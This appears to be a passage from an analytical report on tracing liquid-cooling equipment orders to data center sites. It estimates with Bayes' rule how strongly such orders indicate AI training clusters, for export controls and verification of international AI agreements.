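| Distributor | delivery address | capacity of the units | sometimes |
| Contractor | yes | of the whole building | sometimes |
| Service company | yes | approximate real load | sometimes |
| Operator or landlord | yes | yes | its direct customer |

An investigator would learn most by combining the contractor's records, which can link a heat load to an address, with the server maker's, which can link a type of chip to a buyer. If both list the same address, they show that the site has AI chips and roughly how many.

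They still don't show whether anyone is training a model there. Nobody in the chain except the operator and its customers needs to know, and the operator may not know if it rents out whole servers without inspecting what runs on them. Liquid cooling may also become a weaker sign of AI chips at cloud companies, because Dell'Oro expects these companies to begin using it for general-purpose work in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

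### Orders without an address

Large operators often buy equipment under framework agreements. They reserve a supplier's production for a year or more and decide later where each shipment will go. An operator might commit to 300 CDUs over two years and name a site only a few weeks before each delivery. At the time of the order, the supplier would know the customer and the total capacity, but not how many sites there will be or where.

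The address in the original order can also turn out to be wrong. Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2026) quotes Alex Cordovil on permitting delays, local opposition and very large projects that fall behind schedule. A company whose building is late may send its CDUs to another building that is ready. Delivery and installation records are better evidence of location than orders, but they arrive later, when construction may already be visible from above.

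Factory-built modules change who can trace an order. Zacks reports that Vertiv's partnership with Nvidia includes standardized 12.5 MW modules called OneCore, eight of which would make up a 100 MW site. A company that supplied a part for such a module would ship it to the module factory and lose track of it there. The module's builder knows more than an ordinary CDU maker, because it supplies the power equipment, cooling and controls together and has to deliver them to a prepared site. One module also exceeds the 10 MW at which BIS advises exporters to look more closely at a data center, so a single delivery could be significant.

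### What can the public see?

Company results show how much equipment customers are ordering, but very little about who those customers are. Vertiv reported net sales of $4.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, while its orders more than doubled. Orders growing faster than sales suggest that more construction is coming, but they don't show whether it will consist of a few giant AI campuses or hundreds of smaller halls.

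A single quarter can also be misleading. Vertiv's orders in the last quarter of 2025 were up 252 percent on the year before, and its unfilled orders reached $15 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026). The company said it would move away from quarterly order reporting because the numbers were so volatile. A few very large contracts could cause swings of this size, but the results don't identify them. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose sales to any customer that provides at least 10 percent of their revenue, but not to name the customer.

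Announcements of individual orders are somewhat more useful. Those for the Munters orders described earlier gave the type of equipment, the value and the delivery dates. Patel identifies the larger package of chillers, CDUs and air handlers, worth about $183 million, as an order for colocation. This narrows down the kind of buyer, but a colocation company could install the equipment for almost any tenant. To find the site, an analyst would have to match the delivery dates with construction at known sites, and several might fit.

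Permits, by contrast, start with an address. A mechanical permit can list a building's chillers and pumps, sometimes by model. In the United States, air-quality permits commonly cover backup generators and can also cover wet cooling towers, because escaping droplets leave mineral particles in the air. The permit for Google's Omaha site gave the water flow through its towers, for this or a similar reason.

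CDUs and dry coolers are the most informative equipment about the servers, but they are the least likely to need an environmental permit because they burn no fuel and evaporate little or no water. A warm-water AI site might therefore have fewer public records than an older data center with cooling towers. Building plans could still show the CDUs, but local authorities may withhold the plans for security or commercial reasons, and practices vary by location.

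### Looking for hidden sites

Supplier records could help with international agreements because a state would have to show that it had no secret data centers. Baker and colleagues divide verification into accounting for the use of known AI data centers and checking that nobody has hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips. Suppliers' information could help with the hidden sites, but Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement to stronger methods, which include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Those methods might also reach suppliers' workers, since a pipefitter or coolant technician who worked at a secret site would know about it even if the invoices didn't reveal it.

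*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking customs data for imports of important AI hardware that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. It also suggests that banks could flag unusually large purchases. For cooling, the customs check would compare the capacity of imported CDUs with the power of the declared data centers.

Spare equipment makes this comparison very imprecise. In the designs described earlier, a 100 MW site had between 120 and 238 MW of CDU capacity, depending on how many spares the operator wanted. A country with 1,000 MW of declared sites could therefore own 1,200 to 2,380 MW of CDUs for those sites alone. A hidden 100 MW site would add 120 to 238 MW, which could easily go unnoticed within that range. Inspectors could narrow the range by counting the units at every declared site, but they would need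 access to all of those sites.

Evasion is also easier than with chips. Wasil and colleagues point out that a buyer could use shell companies to get around financial monitoring, or make chips locally to avoid customs. Very few countries can make advanced AI chips, but many can make pumps, heat exchangers and steel pipe. China, the country most often discussed in this context, has its own suppliers and is trying to move more of the supply chain within its borders.

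Purchase records could still reveal some sites that satellites miss. According to Wasil and colleagues, an operator could hide a data center by pumping its heat into a large body of water. The site could then do without chillers, towers and dry coolers, but any liquid-cooled chips would still need cold plates and pumps. Supplier records are most likely to help if a government already suspects a particular company or place and can ask about it directly.

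### Checking a declared buyer

Export controls already use cooling in reverse, to check whether a declared site could run the chips it ordered. BIS lists missing cooling capacity among its warning signs for chip sellers. It also advises sellers to ask the data center for a written statement that it can run the chips, and to confirm this through a site visit or an independent auditor.

For example, a customer might order 20 GB200 racks for a hall with 1 MW of air cooling and no facility water. By HPE's figures, the racks would give off up to 2.6 MW of heat. The hall could cool only seven of them, even with radiator cabinets to release the heat into the room. The customer may be planning to send the other 13 elsewhere.

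The warning has some legal force. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that ignoring one of these signs can be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation, and that BIS may hold the seller liable. BIS also says that exporters may not "self-blind", so a seller can't avoid liability by never asking about the cooling.

Missing capacity doesn't prove that a customer is diverting chips. The building may be unfinished, or the chips may have arrived before the cooling plant, as perhaps happened at Colossus 2. A reasonable seller would ask for the construction schedule before refusing the sale. The guidance doesn't specify how much cooling is enough, so the seller also has to decide how large a shortfall should cause concern.

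A site that passes the check provides weaker evidence. A smuggler could rent a suitable hall, show it to the inspector and move the servers out afterwards. This is easier with air-cooled servers because they can run in many places. The 1 MW hall that could cool only seven GB200 racks could run 98 air-cooled H100 servers at their rated 10.2 kW each. The export rule of November 2026 begins to apply at 95 such servers. Liquid-cooled racks are harder to divert because someone has to prepare the plumbing at the real destination, but that destination could be another ordinary AI data center.

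This check avoids much of the difficulty of tracing an order. The seller starts with an address, and an honest customer that wants the chips has a reason to provide the CDU invoices, delivery notes and test reports. The seller can ask the CDU maker to confirm that those documents are genuine without seeing the maker's other orders.

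## How much should an order change an observer's mind?

An observer who has traced a cooling order to a building still has to decide how likely it is that the building will hold an AI cluster. That depends on how likely a cluster was before the observer heard of the order, and on how much more often AI clusters place such orders than other projects do. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

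odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the number of cases in which something is true divided by the number in which it is false. If 50 of 1,000 projects are AI clusters, the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the share of AI clusters that show a sign divided by the share of other projects that show it. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

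### A thousand projects

The inputs in this example are assumptions, chosen to be roughly plausible.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Large AI clusters among 1,000 data center projects | 50 |
| Clusters that order some liquid cooling | 90% |
| Other projects that order some liquid cooling | 15% |
| Clusters that order at least 50 MW of CDU capacity | 80% |
| Other projects that order at least 50 MW of CDU capacity | 0.5% |
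| Large AI clusters that mainly serve finished models | half |

Suppose the observer learns only that a project has ordered some liquid cooling. That is true of 90 percent of the clusters (45) and 15 percent of the other projects (about 142). The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15 = 6, which raises the odds of a large AI cluster from 1:19 to 6:19, and the probability from 5 to 24 percent. About three in four of these orders are false alarms.

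An order for at least 50 MW of CDU capacity could come from 40 of the clusters but only about five of the other projects. The likelihood ratio is 160, and the chance that the order is for a training cluster is 89 percent.

If half of AI clusters mainly serve models, the chance that the project is a training cluster is about 45 percent. No cooling order could raise that chance above 50 percent, because training and serving sites buy the same equipment.

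A project that places no 50 MW order still has a 1 percent chance of being a large AI cluster, down from 5 percent.

### Why size matters so much

Ignoring orders below 50 MW misses only five of the 45 clusters that order liquid cooling and removes 29 of every 30 false alarms. The many ordinary buyers of liquid cooling mostly use it for a few racks, so their orders are small.

Part of the ratio of 160 comes from the site's size, not from its use of liquid cooling. Suppose that all 50 clusters and 95 of the other projects need at least 50 MW of cooling of any kind. For an observer who knows only that a project is this big, the ratio is 10 and the chance that it is a cluster is 34 percent. Among these big projects, 40 of the 50 clusters and about five of the 95 others order 50 MW of CDUs, a ratio of 16. The two ratios multiply to 160. An observer who already knows a site's size from a permit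 should therefore multiply the odds by 16, not 160, after learning of the order.

Because operators buy spares, a threshold set in CDU capacity corresponds to a smaller amount of IT power. In the designs described earlier, a 100 MW site had 120 to 238 MW of CDUs, so an order for 50 MW of CDUs could belong to a site with only 21 to 42 MW of IT power. The Federation of American Scientists counts data centers as hyperscale from 50 to 100 MW. An observer looking for sites of that size would need a threshold somewhere between 60 and 240 MW of CDU capacity.

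The size of an order doesn't help an observer find small clusters. The American export rule of November 2026 starts to apply at about one megawatt of H100s, which a single CDU can cool. Hundreds of ordinary operators could also order a single CDU, so the ratio would be closer to 6 than to 160.

### Checking the assumptions

Nobody has published the share of data center projects that are large AI clusters, and even counts of all projects vary by source. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counts more than 1,500 in development in the United States. Cleanview, a market intelligence company, listed 1,106 planned American projects in June 2026. The trade publication Construction Dive (2026) found that Cleanview's count of planned projects rose by 203 percent between mid-March and late August, and its count of operating ones by 124 percent.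 The number of operating data centers can't have more than doubled in five months, so much of the increase probably comes from more complete records.

For existing buildings, a starting probability of about 5 percent seems right. The number of AI sites that Epoch AI tracks is equal to about 3 percent of the more than 3,000 data centers that Pew Research Center counts as operating in the United States. Some of the tracked sites are abroad, which lowers the share, but Epoch AI probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, which raises it. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 24 percent of facilities had at least 30 MW of IT capacity, double the share in 2023, and 13 percent had a rack of 50 kW or more. So at most 13 percent can be both large and very dense, and about 3 percent would be if the two features were unrelated. Donnellan and colleagues describe dedicated AI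 facilities as still few compared with conventional ones.

New projects are much larger, averaging 300 MW on Cleanview's list, compared with 42 MW for operating data centers. If planned projects below 100 MW averaged 50 MW and those above it averaged 800 MW, a third of the planned projects would be above 100 MW. Developers won't build all of them, since planned capacity is more than ten times operating capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026, but doesn't give the number of smaller ones. For a new American project, the starting chance could plausibly be 20 percent. The 50 MW order would then raise it to 98 percent, and an order for some liquid cooling would raise it to 60 percent.

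The 90 and 80 percent figures for the clusters are probably a little high. The earlier estimate was that 75 to 90 percent of new frontier-scale capacity is liquid-cooled, and some of those sites will order less than 50 MW at a time. That estimate is also a share of power, not of projects.

The best evidence on the 15 percent figure is the Uptime Institute's finding that about a fifth of operators used direct liquid cooling in 2025. That finding covers organizations rather than projects, and includes those that use liquid cooling for AI. Replacing 15 percent with 22 percent, the higher of Uptime's two figures for that year, lowers the chance of a training cluster after an order for some liquid cooling from 24 to 18 percent.

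Another survey gives a much higher figure. Liu (2026) reports in *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands* that 63 percent of 985 IT decision-makers said their data centers already supported AI. Among operators with AI workloads, 49 percent said they used two-phase immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that boils as it absorbs their heat. If those operators are the same 63 percent, at least 31 percent of all respondents use liquid cooling, which would lower the chance to 13 percent. But it is hard to believe that two-phase immersion is more common than air cooling, which the survey puts at 44 percent. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that operators tend to favor water-based coolant with 25 percent glycol. Some of Liu's respondents may not have known which system they had.

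No direct evidence supports the 0.5 percent figure, because no public source gives both the sizes of CDU orders and what each buyer did with the equipment. Under the decomposition above, the figure implies that only about 5 percent of large conventional projects order this much liquid cooling. That is plausible for company data centers, but landlords who prepare empty halls for AI tenants could push the share higher.

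Measuring such a low rate would take a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 0.5 percent, an analyst would have to check about 600 projects that were not AI clusters and find no 50 MW orders among them. A CDU maker could begin with its own order book, but would also need a list of conventional projects that bought nothing from it.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence above.

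| Input | Original value | Range | Chance of a large AI cluster after a 50 MW order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that are large AI clusters | 5% | 2 to 20% | 77 to 98% |
| Clusters that place the order | 80% | 60 to 90% | 86 to 90% |
| Other projects that place the order | 0.5% | 2 to 0.1% | 68 to 98% |

The estimate depends most on the share of other projects that place the order, which is also the only input without evidence. Because that share is so small, a few more projects would change the estimate a lot. If landlords at ten more of the 950 other projects each ordered 50 MW of CDUs for empty halls, the chance that a project with such an order is a training cluster would fall from 89 to 73 percent.

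The share of clusters that place the order hardly affects what an observer should conclude from seeing an order, but it determines how many clusters a search for orders would find. At 60 percent, the search would miss 20 of the 50.

The chance is 38 percent if all three inputs are at the pessimistic end of their ranges, and above 99 percent if all three are at the optimistic end. An observer can be fairly sure that a 50 MW order is strong evidence, but shouldn't treat the 89 percent figure as exact.

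For an observer looking for training clusters, the split between training and serving matters more than any of these. The chance of a training cluster after a 50 MW order is 22 percent if a quarter of large AI clusters mainly train models, and 67 percent if three quarters do.

The evidence on this split comes from companies' budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and serving, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, so R&D took about 60 percent. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 79 and 95 percent of their computing budgets on R&D in the parts of 2025 that their stock market filings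 cover.

These shares probably overstate training. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Many large AI sites also belong to or serve companies other than the frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. If half of their computing went to R&D, frontier R&D would use less than a quarter of the world's total. The share at the largest sites is probably higher, because those developers need the most chips in one place.

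A company's budget also doesn't show how it divides training and serving among buildings. A company that uses half its computing for training could have one site for training and another for serving, or two sites that each do both. In the second case, "mainly trains" is not a useful category, and the observer would do better to ask whether a site ever trains large models.

### Split orders

Suppose a cluster needs 120 MW of CDU capacity and its builder places three orders of 40 MW, perhaps because the work is phased. Each order falls below the threshold.

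In the original example, five clusters and about 138 other projects order some liquid cooling but less than 50 MW. That is 10 percent of the clusters and 14.5 percent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.69. Such an order is therefore slight evidence against a large AI cluster and lowers the chance of one from 5 to 3.5 percent. An observer who saw only one of the three orders would become less suspicious of a real cluster.

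If half of the 40 clusters that would have met the threshold split their orders in this way, the observer would miss 30 of the 50 clusters instead of 10. An order above the threshold would still be good evidence, with an 81 percent chance of being for a training cluster.

When the supplier knows the address, adding up all the orders for it solves the problem. But under a framework agreement the supplier may know only the customer, and adding up orders by customer creates new false alarms. A landlord that buys 6 MW of CDUs for each of ten ordinary halls would appear to have placed a single 60 MW order. If this raised the share of other projects that meet the test from 0.5 to 2 percent, the chance would fall to 68 percent.

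The three orders are also not separate pieces of evidence. After a project's first order, further orders are much less surprising, so they deserve much smaller ratios. A company that expands its server room twice, for example, also places three orders. Applying the ratio of 6 for "some liquid cooling" to each order would give a combined ratio of 216 and a chance of 92 percent, which is too high.

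### Adding other evidence

The same caution applies to different kinds of evidence. Bayes' rule allows an observer to multiply ratios only if each new ratio takes the earlier evidence into account:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign among projects that show the first

A large power supply adds no further evidence once an observer knows about the cooling order. Any project that orders 50 MW of CDUs needs a large power supply, whatever its computers do. In the example, both the 40 clusters and the five false alarms have one, so the correct ratio for the power supply is 1 and the chance stays at 89 percent. The power supply has a ratio of 10 only when considered by itself, because all 50 clusters but only 95 of the other projects are big enough to need 50 MW of cooling and therefore a large power supply. Someone who multiplied this 10 by the 160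 for the cooling order would get 1,600 and a chance of nearly 99 percent, which makes the chance of a false alarm look nine times smaller than it is.

Satellite images and power monitoring are useful checks on each other when the question is whether a building is a data center, but they are not independent evidence of what a data center does. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent channels that narrow down the candidates when combined. A data center disguised as a warehouse may still draw suspicious amounts of power, and an image can help distinguish a data center from a paper mill when power readings can't. But a large cryptocurrency mine would stand out both in its power records and in its cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each, which is large enough to stand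 out in both.

Satellite detection and power use also become less reliable signs as sites get smaller. Below about 10 MW, satellite detection becomes unreliable and a site's power use resembles that of hospitals, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. An operator that generates its own electricity may leave no utility records.

Power supply is a better sign of whether and when a site will run. Brennan Church of Hut 8, a data center developer, told Construction Dive that major electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, and that a finished building can't start up without it. If a customer orders 50 MW of CDUs for a site with a 5 MW grid connection and no generators, the units may be going elsewhere.

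An order for network equipment adds more evidence to a cooling order because the two have different causes. A training cluster needs fast switches and optical cables to connect thousands of chips. A bitcoin mine needs very little of this, and a landlord with an empty hall has no servers to connect. Suppose that 90 percent of clusters with a 50 MW cooling order also buy such a network, compared with 30 percent of other projects with that order. These figures are assumptions too. They make the network purchase three times as likely for a cluster as for another project, so seeing it raises the chance that the project is a training cluster from 89 to 96 percent. The remaining false alarms would mostly be scientific supercomputers, which need similar networks.

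Records of chip deliveries can leave little doubt about whether a building holds AI chips, and the cooling order then adds little evidence on that question. It can still help show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI's coverage of buildings has since grown. If a company is known to own 50,000 chips and has bought enough cooling for them at only one address, the chips are probably there.

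How much hiring adds to the evidence from a cooling order depends on the job. According to the Uptime Institute, operators' own facility staff often run the large coolant distribution units. The order therefore already makes advertisements for liquid cooling technicians at the site likely, and seeing them adds almost no evidence. Hiring engineers who specialize in large training runs is better evidence of what a company does, but those engineers can work far from the data center.

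| Evidence | Main cause | What it adds to a 50 MW cooling order |
|---|---|---|
| Large power supply | total load | whether and when the site can run |
| Fast network equipment | many chips working together | fewer false alarms from mines and empty halls |
| Chip deliveries | AI chips | near certainty about the chips |
| Cooling technicians | liquid cooling | almost nothing |
| Training engineers | the company's work | what the company does, but not where |

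Sources can also overlap because they repeat the same claim. A news story, a permit and a press release may all take their capacity figure from the developer's plan, and all three would be wrong if the developer later scaled the plan back. A new photograph of the site avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the plan.

### Evidence of training

To tell training from serving, an observer needs evidence of how the chips are connected or what they are calculating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes several kinds.

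Training and serving users need different connections because training chips have to keep exchanging updates to one shared model, while a chip that serves users only has to communicate with the group of chips that holds its copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting a site to groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the updates needed for a large training run. Such limits would be strong evidence against large-scale training at a site. Fast links throughout the site are weaker evidence for training, because a company may install them just to keep the option of training.

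Scher and Thiergart also propose that operators keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors could check it by rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 30 days. If inspectors had verified 95 percent of the chip time, the same run would take about 600 days in the remaining 5 percent.

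Power readings are less reliable. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify work from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would make classification easier, because inspectors could record what known jobs look like. Internet traffic is a poor substitute for measurements inside the building because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, and the little that leaves is easy to hide.

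Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Suppose a worker at a site with a 50 MW cooling order says the site trains models, and workers would say this at 90 percent of training sites and 10 percent of all others. The statement is nine times as likely at a training site, so it would raise the chance of a training cluster from 45 to 88 percent. Eliminating every remaining false alarm from the cooling evidence would raise that chance only from 45 to 50 percent.
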